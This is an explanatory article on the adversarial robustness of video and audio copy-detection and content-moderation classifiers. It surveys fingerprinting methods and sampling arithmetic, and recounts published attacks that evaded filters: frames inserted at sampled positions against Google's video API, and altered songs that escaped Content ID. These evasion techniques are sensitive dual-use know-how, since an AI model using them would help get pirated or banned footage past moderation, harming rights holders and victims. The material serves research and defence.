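# Adversarial robustness of video classifiers used for copyright and content identification

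## How platforms identify video automatically

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving correct results when someone deliberately alters its input to cause errors. It matters to video platforms because software checks new uploads first. YouTube receives hundreds of hours of video every minute, far more than its staff could watch, so it uses automated systems to search for copyrighted works and for material that is illegal or breaks the site's rules. Someone who can alter a video so that the software reaches a different result, but viewers see no important difference, can get banned material past the filter or, in some cases, get a harmless video blocked.

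People often use "classifier" for both copy detection systems and video classifiers, which work differently and fail in different ways.

### Copy detection and video classifiers

Copy detection means deciding whether an upload contains a known work. The platform computes a compact code, called a fingerprint, from the upload and compares it with the fingerprints of works it already holds. The best-known example is Content ID, YouTube's copyright system, which scans each new upload against reference files supplied by copyright owners. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, a match produces a claim. Depending on the owner's settings, YouTube may then block the video, run advertisements on it for the owner's benefit, or track its viewing figures, and the outcome can differ by country.

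Platforms use the same principle against child sexual abuse material, except that nobody has to share the original material. Assessors at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, look at each picture or video and then share only a hash, a string of letters and numbers computed from the file. IWF's *All-time hash data* counts 3,224,085 hashes on the list at the end of 2025, 175,011 of them from videos. YouTube also keeps its own database. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, once YouTube's staff have identified a video as illegal and reported it to the American clearinghouse for such cases, the company hashes it, removes later uploads that match and reports those too. Google says the matching tool, CSAI Match, looks for known segments of video, so it does not need to find the whole file.

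Developers train a video classifier on a large number of labelled examples, and it then assigns labels such as "violence" or "car" to new videos without comparing them to a reference file. According to Google's *What is CSAM?*, hash matching finds known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), while classifiers look for new material, which specialist reviewers then confirm. The Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* explains that classifiers are needed because hash matching cannot identify material that nobody has hashed yet. Once a reviewer confirms material that a classifier has found, it can be added to the hash database.

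A classifier may label a clip "car chase", but it cannot tell whether the clip comes from a film that somebody owns. Identifying the film takes a copy detector, which would find no match for a car chase that a user shot yesterday.

The harm done by a wrong match depends on how the system is used. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) compares a copyright filter with a phone app that names songs. The app's developers can assume that every clip is a known song, and a wrong guess does no harm. A copyright filter faces an open-set problem because nearly all uploads match nothing in its collection, and a wrong match may bar people from uploading their own work. Operators therefore have to tune these filters to avoid false matches, which can let some altered copies go undetected.

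### One upload, step by step

If a user uploads a ten-minute video at 30 frames per second, the platform first decodes the compressed file into 18,000 frames. Neighbouring frames are usually almost identical, and examining every one costs money, so many systems use frame sampling, which means they examine only some of the frames. At one frame per second, the system examines 600 frames and skips the other 17,400.

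In copy detection, the system computes a fingerprint from each of the 600 frames and searches the reference collection for the closest ones. *The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos et al., 2023), a report on a copy-detection research contest, explains that large systems do this in two stages. A fast search first produces a shortlist of candidate works. A slower step, which would take far too much computation to run on the whole collection, then lines up the upload with each candidate in time. If the candidate is a two-hour film, the system fills a table of 600 rows and 7,200 columns with similarity scores, one for every pair of frames. A copied scene appears as a diagonal line in the table: second 41 of the upload matches second 3,015 of the film, second 42 matches second 3,016, and so on. The system traces this line to find when the scene starts and ends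 in both videos.

The system next compares the result with a threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent uploads but misses more copies. The false-match rate, which is how often a system reports a match for material not in the reference collection, is hard to control in large collections. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), who tested 35 fingerprinting methods in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, estimate that a service holding millions of files needs a rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower. Even at that rate, an upload compared with a million unrelated files has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a false match.

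Copyright owners set some of the conditions for a Content ID claim. They can require the matching part to reach a minimum length, or a minimum percentage of the upload or of the reference file, and they can choose whether the audio, the video or both must match. YouTube's *Best practices for references* adds that owners can send questionable matches to manual review.

A video classifier can start from the same 600 frames. For each frame, a neural network computes features (lists of numbers that describe what the picture contains) and uses them to score each label. Pooling then combines the frame scores into one score per label for the whole video, for instance by taking the average or the highest. Some models pool the features before computing scores, and others process short runs of frames together so that motion affects the result.

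Google Cloud sells a detector for sexual content that rates each frame of a video separately, ignores the sound, and returns a likelihood from "very unlikely" to "very likely", according to its *Detect explicit content in videos*. Cloudinary, a company that hosts media for other businesses, builds a moderation service on these ratings. Its default rejection level is "likely", and a single frame can be enough to reject a video. Cloudinary marks such videos "rejected" and the others "approved". YouTube uses its own classifiers more cautiously. They learn from human reviewers' past decisions and may act alone when their confidence is high, but in most cases they only flag the video for a person to review.

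Some platforms now add a video-language model, which takes video and text as input and answers in text, to this chain. Such models take a lot of compute to run. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a cascade for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, in which a small model screens every video and a large video-language model examines only those it flags. Uploads that the small model passes as low-risk never reach the large one, so the small model limits how robust the whole cascade can be. *UNIVID* (2026) reports on one company's moderation system, which is built around a video-language model that writes descriptions of videos. The company says the new system cut the violations that slipped through by 42.7% and wrongful enforcement by 37.0%. These figures measure accuracy on the platform's traffic, not resistance to deliberate attempts to fool the model.

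### Three ways to fingerprint a video

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash such as MD5, computed from a file's raw bytes. Identical files give identical hashes, but changing a single bit gives an entirely different one, so the method finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint designed to change little when someone compresses or resizes the picture. According to the survey *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (Chen, Gan and Yu, 2024), a perceptual hash should stay stable under harmless processing and differ clearly between works, but these two requirements work against each other. The British *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* recommend perceptual matching for intimate images shared without consent, and fall back on cryptographic hashes for video only where the available hash list does not allow anything better.

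Several video methods build on PDQ, a perceptual hash for still pictures. Facebook released it in 2019 together with a video method, TMK+PDQF. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) describes both as part of the company's tools for detecting harmful content. PDQ shrinks the picture and applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It keeps 256 of the resulting values and writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the rest. To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions at which they differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 positions on average. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test of Facebook's tools for the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, reports that PDQ's developers regard 30 or fewer differences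 as a confident match.

vPDQ applies PDQ to video frame by frame and measures the share of frames that match. The project's page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, gives an example with one hash per second. Two frames match if their hashes differ in at most 31 positions, and the videos match if at least 80% of the frames in the known video have a partner somewhere in the upload. For a one-minute clip with 60 distinct frames, that means 48 of them. The order of the frames plays no part. In this example extra footage in the upload does not count against a match either, so vPDQ can find a short clip inside a long video.

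TMK+PDQF condenses a whole video into a code of fixed size. It converts the video to 15 frames per second and computes PDQF features for each frame, the 256 values that PDQ would then convert to 0s and 1s. It then averages these features over the whole video. This plain average contains no information about when anything happened, so the method also computes a set of weighted averages, with weights that rise and fall over time like sine and cosine waves. To compare two videos, the software first calculates the cosine similarity of their plain averages, a score that reaches 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. It compares the weighted averages only if this score passes a threshold (the developers recommend 0.7). The method works best for copies of the same length as the original, since adding or removing footage shifts every average.

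Learned frame descriptors replace the fixed recipe with a neural network. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) describe a widely used one, SSCD, in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. In training, a program makes two edited versions of every picture in a batch, for example by cropping, blurring, adding text or emoji, or mixing in part of another picture. The network turns each version into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network so that versions of the same picture receive similar lists. For two versions i and j of one picture, the penalty in its basic form is

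−log [ exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik) ]

where s_ij is the cosine similarity of the two lists, multiplied by a constant, and the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch. The penalty becomes small only when the two copies resemble each other much more than they resemble anything else. A further term pushes each list away from its nearest unrelated neighbour, which makes it easier to use one threshold for all kinds of picture. In the 2023 contest the organisers applied SSCD to one frame per second as a baseline, and the three leading teams also began with descriptors for single frames.

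For the ten-minute upload, the three methods examine and store very different amounts of data:

| Method | Frames examined | Size of fingerprint | Basis of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| vPDQ | 600 | about 19 KB | share of frames with a close hash |
| TMK+PDQF | 9,000 | 258 KB, whatever the length | similarity of averages over time |
| SSCD, one frame per second | 600 | about 1.2 MB (512 numbers per frame) | closest pairs of frames, then alignment in time |

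Methods that compare single frames have trouble with nearly blank ones, such as black screens, because unrelated films may both contain them. PDQ therefore comes with a quality score, which lets vPDQ skip frames with too little detail. In the 2023 contest, false matches between empty frames made one version of the SSCD baseline fail completely until the organisers corrected its scores using a separate set of background pictures.

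### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually small, that someone chooses in order to make a model err. Researchers normally limit its size with a budget. If x is the original video, as a long list of pixel values, and x' is the altered version, the most common budget is

max|x' − x| ≤ ε

No pixel value may change by more than ε, which many papers set to 8/255. Pixel values in ordinary digital video run from 0 to 255, so this limit is 8 grey levels, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. An attack may change every pixel of every frame by the full amount. The limit does not suit attacks that insert new frames and leave the old ones untouched, which are more naturally measured by the number of frames added.

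In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. A researcher who downloads an open video classifier, for example, can calculate whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the score for "violence". In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's output. In 2017, for example, researchers sent altered clips to Google's video-labelling service and read the labels it returned. Transfer means that an attack built on one model also works on another. Saadatpanah and colleagues built an imitation of a music-recognition program, altered two pop songs to defeat it, and found that Content ID also missed the altered songs, although the noise was quite noticeable to listeners. Transfer matters most for closed systems. Anyone can read the code of PDQ and TMK+PDQF, but Content ID is proprietary, so outsiders have to practise on substitutes.

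Evasion makes a system miss material it should find, as when someone alters a film clip until a copy detector no longer recognises it. A forced match makes a system report a false match or label, as when a copy detector identifies a holiday video as a scene from a film, or a classifier labels it "violence". Kazempourradi and colleagues list published attacks of both kinds on perceptual hashes for images. They also point out that the designers of these hashes planned for ordinary processing rather than an adversary, so a good score on compressed and resized copies is weak evidence of security.

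### Who attacks, and why

Pirates have the clearest motive for evasion because a Content ID claim can block their upload or send its advertising income to the copyright owner. People who spread banned footage want it to stay online, or at least long enough for others to copy it. Dalins and colleagues cite the March 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, to show that people can redistribute such footage on a large scale after small changes that defeat cryptographic hashes.

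A copied video may have been edited for innocent reasons. Users crop videos and add filters because they like the result, screen recordings capture the phone's on-screen buttons, and platforms resize and re-encode uploads. The organisers of the 2023 contest list all of these alongside edits made specifically to evade moderation, and a copy detector has to handle both.

People who want someone else's video blocked have a harder task, because they do not control the file that their target uploads. They can try to tamper with the reference collection instead, since an owner can claim any video that matches their reference file, even if that file should not be there. The risk depends largely on who may add to the collection. YouTube gives access only to copyright owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that users frequently upload, and it can withdraw access from those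 who repeatedly make erroneous claims. At the IWF, human assessors view every item of abuse imagery before its hash is added to the list. A video classifier has no reference collection, so an attacker who wants a false label has to alter the video itself, for instance by circulating a doctored clip that others reuse in their uploads.

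## Why a few frames can decide the result

When a system examines one frame a second of a video that runs at 25 frames a second, 24 of every 25 frames have no effect on the result. An altered frame's effect depends on whether the system samples it and how the system combines it with the other frames. An analyst can work out much of this with simple arithmetic before running any experiment.

### The attacker's problem

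Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, put the attacker's problem in one line:

find X* such that F(X*) = y* and ‖X* − X‖ ≤ ε

X is the original video, written as a sequence of frames, and X* is the altered one. F is the whole system, from decoding to the final label, and y* is the output the attacker wants. The last term measures the size of the change, and its limit ε is the largest change that still lets a viewer follow the original video.

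This form of the problem describes a forced match, because y* is one particular result. Evasion is usually easier, since any wrong result will do. For music, Saadatpanah and colleagues look for the change that minimises the overlap between the altered song's fingerprint and the original's, while moving no audio sample by more than ε.

F has several steps, and an attacker can target different ones. One option is to add a small adversarial perturbation that fools the neural network analysing each frame. Hosseini and colleagues expect this to be hard for an outside attacker, who does not know the network, and because video compression tends to filter out faint noise. The other option is to control which pictures reach the network. If the sampled frames show a car, the network correctly labels them "car", and a more accurate network would do the same. The error is in treating those frames as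 representative of the video.

The limit ε needs a different unit for each kind of change. For inserted pictures, the natural measure is their number. For noise added to existing frames, Hosseini and colleagues use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score that rises as the copy gets closer to the original. They take 20 decibels as the usual minimum for an acceptable picture, which corresponds to a typical error of about 25 grey levels out of 255. That is about three times the limit of 8 commonly used in laboratory tests.

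### One inserted frame a second

A one-minute video at 25 frames a second has 1,500 frames. Suppose the system examines one frame from each second, 60 in all, and an attacker replaces one frame in each second with a picture of their choice. The attacker has changed 4% of the video.

If the system always samples the first frame of each second, as Google's video-labelling service did in 2017, an attacker can put images in those positions and control all 60 samples from a one-minute video at 25 frames per second. The other 1,440 frames, nearly everything a viewer sees, then do not affect the result.

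If the system instead picks a frame at random from each second, each sample has a 1 in 25 chance of being the attacker's. The expected number is 60 × 0.04 = 2.4. The chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/25)^60 ≈ 0.91

Six or more would turn up in only about 3% of cases. The attacker has gone from controlling every sample to controlling a few.

Sampling more frames does not reduce the attacker's expected share of the sample. In an appendix, Hosseini and colleagues consider the general case, where the system samples L of the r frames in each second and the attacker has replaced K of those r frames. The expected number of the attacker's frames in the sample is KL/r per second, which grows in proportion to L. At five random frames a second, the system examines 300 frames in the minute, and the expected number of the attacker's frames is 12, which is still 4%. However, the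 chance of including at least one rises from 91% to almost 100%. Whether that helps or harms depends on the pooling rule.

### What pooling does with 2.4 frames

Suppose a classifier scores every violent frame 0.95 for "violence" and every harmless frame 0.05. The table shows the average outcome when frames are sampled at random, with 2.4 of the 60 sampled frames coming from the attacker.

| Pooling rule | Harmless video, violent frames inserted | Violent video, harmless frames inserted |
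|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Median score | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Share of frames scoring above 0.5 | 4% | 96% |
| Highest score | 0.95 in 91% of cases | 0.95 |

The mean changes by about 0.04 in either direction, too little to change the label. The median does not change, and would change only if the attacker's pictures made up about half of the sample. The result of the share-of-frames rule changes by exactly the attacker's share. Under fixed sampling, however, all 60 scores come from the attacker's pictures, so every rule in the table returns the wrong answer.

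Taking the highest frame score protects well against evasion but poorly against a forced label, because one violent frame is enough to flag a video however many harmless frames surround it. A service that rejects a video because of one frame, as Cloudinary's can, would reject the harmless video nine times out of ten.

The mean is safe here only because the scores cannot go above 1. Some models average features or raw scores, which have no upper limit, and then convert the result to a probability. If ordinary frames have a raw score of −3 and an attacker can craft frames that score 100, making 4% of the frames adversarial raises the mean from −3 to about +1.1 but hardly changes the median.

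In copy detection, a rule based on the share of matching frames can tolerate a good deal of tampering. Under the 80% rule in the vPDQ example, a pirate would have to stop more than 12 of the 60 sampled frames from matching, which under random sampling means altering more than a fifth of the video. The score also depends on which video's frames are counted. That example counts the frames of the known work, whereas Kazempourradi and colleagues score vPDQ by the share of the upload's frames that have a match. By their measure, an untouched one-minute clip inside a ten-minute upload scores only 10%.

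### Passages that fall between samples

Sparse sampling can also fail without any inserted frame, when the system skips the part that matters. Suppose a model examines 16 evenly spaced frames of a two-minute video, including the first and the last, which leaves 15 gaps of 8 seconds each. The model misses a 4-second passage that starts in the first half of a gap, because the passage ends before the next sampled frame. Each gap has 4 seconds of such starting points, for a total of 60 out of a possible 116 seconds, or 52%.

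A passage shorter than the gap between sampled frames goes unsampled with a probability of roughly one minus the ratio of its length to the gap. Someone who knew the sampling positions could place the passage between them. Random sampling removes that advantage but does not make short passages easier to find. Sixteen frames drawn independently at random miss the 4-second passage 58% of the time.

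Even when the system samples the passage, it usually gets only one frame from it. With the scores from the previous example, one frame at 0.95 and fifteen at 0.05 average 0.11, so a system that uses the mean would still pass the video. Sampling once a second guarantees about four frames from the passage, but those are four of 120, and the mean falls to 0.08. Denser sampling therefore helps only if the pooling rule gives weight to a short run of high scores. The problem is worst for video-language models, many of which use a small fixed number of frames. Researchers have measured how often these models skip such passages.

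### Why copyright systems are especially exposed

Saadatpanah and colleagues give three reasons why copyright detection should be easier to attack than most uses of machine learning. The first is that the attacker uploads a digital file directly. Someone who tampers with a road sign has to fool a car's camera across different distances, angles and lighting, while an altered video or song reaches the server without passing through a camera or microphone. This advantage is limited because platforms re-encode uploads, and the compression Hosseini and colleagues describe can weaken a faint perturbation.

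The second reason is the open-set problem. Operators set strict thresholds to avoid false matches, so an altered copy can escape with smaller changes.

The third is that protected and unprotected material can look very similar to the software. Saadatpanah and colleagues compare this with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with many separate categories for breeds of cat and dog. A small change to a picture is enough to make a classifier mistake one breed for a similar one, and classifiers trained to resist attack do far worse on ImageNet than on simpler tasks. Saadatpanah and colleagues say only that copyright systems "may suffer from a similar problem", and their experiments were on music.

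Kazempourradi and colleagues later found some evidence for the third reason in still pictures. Their collection of product photographs contained many near-copies, such as the same artwork on different phone cases. With most of these removed, the copy-detection network SSCD found 72.5% of altered copies at a threshold meant to give false matches for 1% of unregistered pictures. When the researchers left the near-copies in and counted them as separate works, they needed a higher threshold to keep them apart, and SSCD found only 23.6% of altered copies. Video has similar cases, such as two broadcasters' footage of the same goal.

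Saadatpanah and colleagues also argue that choosing a different type of fingerprint offers little protection. Standard attacks apply directly to fingerprints computed by a neural network, and an attacker can often rewrite a hand-designed fingerprinting algorithm as a small neural network and attack it the same way. Training the network on common edits such as borders and noise does not protect it from these attacks.

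### The price of a looser threshold

An obvious response to altered copies is to accept weaker matches. The size of the reference collection limits how far an operator can go. If a system compares each upload with N references, and each comparison with an unrelated reference gives a false match with probability p, the expected number of false matches per innocent upload is

N × p

If an innocent upload is compared with N references, and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is at most N × p, whether or not the comparisons are independent. With ten million references and a p of one in ten million, an innocent upload gets one false match on average. Keeping N × p at or below 0.01 ensures that no more than 1% of innocent uploads are falsely matched. For ten million references, that means a p of about one in a billion.

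When copies are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can produce more wrong claims than correct ones. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads a day and 10,000 of them are copies. If its system finds 80% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000 uploads, it makes 8,000 correct claims and 9,900 wrong ones.

A false-match rate of one in a billion is also hard to verify. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their thresholds using about 2.7 billion comparisons, which would contain about three false matches at that rate. They required at least five to report a result, so the strictest rate they could test was one in a hundred million. At that rate, some 64-bit hashes had no usable threshold, because unrelated pictures had identical codes too often.

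Their results on still images show how much a looser threshold helps and hurts. They searched for altered copies in a collection of 98,985 images. In the comparison below, they accepted a match only if at least 12 local details also lined up geometrically with the original. DINOv2-S is a general-purpose image network.

| Method | Threshold | Altered copies found | Unregistered pictures falsely matched |
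|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | strict | 60.4% | 0.4% |
| DINOv2-S | loose | 79.3% | 16.4% |
| PDQ | strict | 48.1% | 0.5% |
| PDQ | loose | 55.9% | 9.6% |

The loose threshold allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons before the geometric check. With DINOv2-S, it found 19 more of every 100 copies but produced about 40 times as many false matches. With PDQ, it found only 8 more of every 100 copies and produced about 19 times as many false matches. These figures come from a collection of 100,000 items. At a fixed threshold, the expected number of false matches grows in proportion to the collection, so it would be a hundred times higher for ten million items.

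A video matcher can reduce false matches by requiring many frames to agree in the right order, which unrelated videos rarely do by chance. But each extra frame it requires means an attacker can evade it by altering one fewer. If a match requires 50 of 60 frames, altering 11 is enough to prevent it, compared with 51 if it requires only 10. A looser threshold also makes it easier to force a false match, because a doctored file doesn't have to match the work it imitates as closely.

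### Whether viewers notice a single frame

The inserted-frame attack is most useful if viewers don't see the inserted frames. Hosseini and colleagues say they wouldn't. They cite research suggesting that the visual system needs about 50 milliseconds to take in a picture, and each frame lasts only 40 milliseconds at 25 frames a second. They report no test with viewers.

Perception research gives this claim less support than it needs. Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, showed people sequences of six or twelve unfamiliar photographs for 13 to 80 milliseconds each. Viewers had to say whether a picture matching a short description, such as "swan" or "traffic jam", had appeared. They did better than chance at every speed, even when they got the description only after the sequence. Performance fell gradually as display times got shorter, with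 no sharp drop below 50 milliseconds. The 50-millisecond figure comes largely from estimates of how long signals take to travel up through the brain's visual areas and back, a round trip that is necessary for conscious sight according to some theories.

Critics objected that photographs are poor masks. An open sky in the next picture, for example, does little to erase the one before, so the brain may keep processing a picture after it has left the screen. When researchers repeated the test with masks of densely packed coloured lines, viewers did no better than chance at 13 and 27 milliseconds but still succeeded at 53. A 40-millisecond video frame falls between 27 and 53, but the frames around it are ordinary scenes, so video is more like the original experiment than the stricter one.

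In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018) showed 17 people streams of 11 pictures and asked whether each stream contained a face. At 34 milliseconds per picture, about one frame at 30 frames a second, the viewers' sensitivity score was 3.58, where 0 means guessing. A viewer with no bias towards "yes" or "no" would be right about 96% of the time at that score. At 17 milliseconds the score was 1.95, which corresponds to being right about 84% of the time.

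VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, argues that people can sort a scene into a broad category such as "contains an animal" when a mask follows after about 30 milliseconds, but that conscious awareness of the scene may take considerably longer. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) still uses roughly 50 milliseconds as the threshold of conscious perception.

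None of these experiments reproduces the attack. Their participants knew to look for something, unlike someone watching a film. But they saw each target only once, among pictures that all differed from each other, while the attack repeats a foreign picture every second in footage that otherwise changes smoothly. A viewer might well notice a regular flicker without being able to say what the picture showed. Many viewers would probably miss the details of an inserted frame, but we cannot assume that they would notice nothing.

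How much a visible flicker matters depends on the attacker's aim. The formal limit ε requires only that viewers can still follow the original video, and one visibly altered frame a second easily meets it. A person re-uploading banned footage may not care about the flicker, but someone who circulates a doctored clip in the hope that others will reuse it needs the change to go unnoticed.

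## Tests on commercial services

In March 2017 Google announced the Cloud Video Intelligence API, a labelling service that other companies could build into their own software. In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) of the University of Washington reported tests from 24 March in which they got the API to label a video about animals as an Audi. A longer paper, with tests from April, explained why the method worked.

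For each video, the API returned labels for the whole video, a list of shot changes, and labels for each shot. The researchers worked through Google's public demonstration website, so their attack was black-box.

### Finding the sampled frames

Hosseini and colleagues first submitted the same video several times. The API returned identical labels, confidence scores and shot changes each time, so it was evidently not picking frames at random. An outsider can study such a system by changing one thing at a time.

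They then made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same photograph of a building. The API returned ten labels, including "Building", "Facade" and "Courthouse". Next they replaced the first frame of every second with a photograph of a car. At 25 frames a second, 96% of the video still showed the building, but all 14 labels now described a car, from "Vehicle" to "Audi A6". When they put the car in the second frame of every second instead, the building labels returned. None of the later positions produced a car label either.

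In ordinary footage, a label might change because of what is in the scene at that moment. The repeated photograph avoids this problem, since the two altered videos contained the same pictures in the same proportions and differed only in where the car appeared.

The test also showed that the API read the other frames. A car in any position triggered a shot change, so the API always reported 60 shots for the one-minute video. It must have compared neighbouring frames throughout the video to find the cuts, and then used one frame in 25 to decide what the video showed.

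The researchers got the same result with videos of different content, length, frame rate, quality and compression format. They never saw Google's code, so they could show only that the API behaved as if it labelled just the first frame of each second.

### Twelve forced labels

The researchers tested the attack on three sample videos from Google's demonstration site, using four photographs: a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop. In April they put one photograph in the first frame of every second of a video. The table gives the API's top label for each pair of video and photograph, with its confidence score.

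| Inserted picture | "Animals" | "GoogleFiber" | "JaneGoodall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Audi, 98% | Audi, 98% | Audi, 98% |
| Building | Building, 97% | Classical architecture, 95% | Classical architecture, 95% |
| Plate of food | Pasta, 99% | Noodle, 99% | Pasta, 99% |
| Laptop | Laptop, 98% | Laptop, 98% | Laptop, 98% |

Without the insertions, the labels for "Animals" included "Wildlife" and "Zoo". The scores hardly vary along each row, as one would expect if none of the original footage reached the labelling model.

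The March test used half as many insertions, one every two seconds, or 2% of the frames. The top label again described the inserted picture in all twelve cases. Some scores were lower than in April, with the laptop at 91% and the building in "Animals" at 89%.

Half of the sampled frames were genuine, so sampling alone does not explain the March result. The researchers do not discuss this, but one possible reason is that genuine frames show many different things, so no single label collects much support, while the inserted picture is the same every time. When the researchers inserted pictures less often than every two seconds, some videos received labels for both the picture and the original content.

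Changing all the shot labels required inserting one picture every second. The service labels each shot separately, so a short shot would probably keep its correct labels if its only sampled frame came from the original video.

Twelve successes out of twelve is a small sample. Even if the pairs had been drawn at random from all possible videos, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The pairs were not random, since all three videos came from Google's own demonstration. The researchers say that the attack also worked consistently on several other videos, but they do not give a number. The building-and-car experiment is better evidence than the count because it identifies a cause unrelated to what the video shows.

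### Why plain pictures worked better than adversarial noise

The researchers also tried videos made of pictures with standard adversarial perturbations, but the API resisted them. The paper reports this in a one-sentence footnote with no figures.

The likely reasons are the two obstacles that Hosseini and colleagues had expected, an unknown network and video compression. Neither obstacle affects an inserted photograph of an Audi, because any competent network can recognise a car, even in compressed video.

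Other tests from the same year suggest that the API's resistance was narrow. Hosseini and colleagues found that the API returned entirely irrelevant labels when they added a small amount of random speckle, which viewers would hardly notice, to the sampled frames. Speckle turns scattered pixels fully black or white, a much larger change to each affected pixel than a typical adversarial perturbation makes, so it may survive compression better.

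*How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns* (Morris, 2017) reported in December 2017 that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had fooled Cloud Vision, Google's service for still images. By altering pixels in a way people could not see, they got it to label a photograph of four machine guns as probably a helicopter. Cloud Vision is a different product and its input does not go through video compression, but the attack shows that closed access did not in itself protect a Google service against optimised noise.

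The Washington researchers also found that blending a faint copy of their picture into the original frame was enough to change the labels. When they inserted one frame a second from another video, the API returned the same labels for both videos. The API ignored sound. Videos with the same pictures but different soundtracks got identical results, so a user who wanted to catch banned speech or music would have needed a separate tool.

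### Hiding and inventing cuts

A second attack targeted the list of shot changes. Hosseini and colleagues wrote a simple detector that counts the pixels of each shade of grey in each frame and reports a cut when the counts change sharply between consecutive frames. On the three sample videos, its cuts mostly matched the API's.

The researchers then altered videos until their own detector failed, and submitted them to Google's API. When they smoothed the few frames around each cut so that abrupt changes became gradual, the API reported each of the three videos as a single shot. In the video of an unchanging building, making one frame slightly brighter caused the API to report a cut where there was none. This was a transfer attack, because they developed the alterations on their own imitation of Google's detector, which contained no neural network.

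To illustrate the harm, the researchers describe a user searching surveillance footage for an event by its shot label. If the software merges the event into a longer shot, the search may miss it.

### From a labelling service to a filter

Hosseini and colleagues warned that someone could get illegal footage past a filter by inserting harmless pictures, but they did not test a filter. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that Google's API was still in private beta and not yet open to all customers. Google did not respond to the site's request for comment before publication.

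Google's API failed in a repeatable way in tests in March and April 2017, when it was on sale or about to be. The tests did not measure how YouTube's checks on uploads would have performed. Google had promoted the API as using models that also served large platforms such as YouTube, but the weakness was in how the API chose frames, and two systems that share a model can choose frames differently.

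The API still samples one frame per second for frame-level labels, according to Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels*, which does not specify the frame's position within the second. The attack depended on knowing that position. An attacker who does not know it would expect to supply only about 4% of the sampled frames, so the Washington researchers proposed random sampling.

A brief search of the research literature found no later re-test of the API, so it is unclear whether the attack would still work. According to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*, the company stopped supporting the service on 14 September 2026, will shut it down a year later, and recommends that customers move to its Gemini models. Gemini has also sampled video at one frame a second by default, but it is a different kind of model, so the 2017 results cannot show how it would respond to inserted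 pictures.

### Altered songs on AudioTag and Content ID

The best-known test of a working copyright filter used music. Saadatpanah and colleagues started from the method behind Shazam, the phone app that identifies songs, because it was one of the few published fingerprinting methods known to have been used commercially. The method turns a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It keeps only the peaks, the points stronger than everything around them, and combines nearby peaks into short codes. Two recordings match if they share enough codes.

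Shazam's engineers designed these steps by hand, so there was no trained network to attack. Saadatpanah and colleagues rebuilt the steps as a small neural network, with one layer to smooth the sound, one to compute the spectrogram and one to find the peaks. The network's gradient shows how a tiny change to each audio sample would affect the fingerprint. Using the gradient to adjust the samples many times, with a limit on the total change, produces a song that sounds much the same but has different peaks.

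Against their own network, the researchers could remove 99% of the codes with changes they say people would not notice. This version of the attack did not carry over well to other systems. It could succeed by shifting each peak very slightly, which a differently built system would probably ignore. For the tests on commercial services, they changed the objective so that peaks had to move further, and allowed larger changes to the sound.

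The first version of their paper covered two songs. The version published in 2020 used 30-second extracts from the top Billboard songs of the previous ten years:

| Service | Songs that escaped detection | Effect on the sound | Random noise needed for a similar effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioTag, a free song-recognition site | 90% | not easily noticeable | about 4 times as strong |
| Content ID | 67% | "quite noticeable", but the song is easy to recognise | about 3 times as strong |

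The last column gives a comparison with random noise. Enough noise makes any recording unrecognisable, so a missed song alone doesn't show that an attack exploited a weakness in the system. Random noise had to be several times stronger than the calculated changes to hide the songs, which shows that those changes did exploit something about how the systems work.

The gap between the two services probably reflects how closely each resembles the imitation. Saadatpanah and colleagues suspect that AudioTag works somewhat like Shazam. On their project page, the University of Maryland's *Attacks on copyright systems*, they say that commercial systems probably rely on trained neural networks and that their imitation is likely very different from those systems. They also say that they are not audio experts and expect that specialists could build stronger attacks. They notified the affected companies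 before publishing.

The 67% figure also depends on how much damage to the sound the researchers accepted, since Content ID missed more songs when the changes were stronger. An attack success rate for music is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of how bad the result sounds.

In *Perception-Aware Attack*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers to rate how far altered clips departed from the originals, and trained a model to predict the ratings. Higher scores are worse, and a score near 4 means the clip is very noisy. They compared the 2020 attack, using its published code, with their own, which hides the changes in added instrumental parts. They uploaded 240 clips per method to a private YouTube channel.

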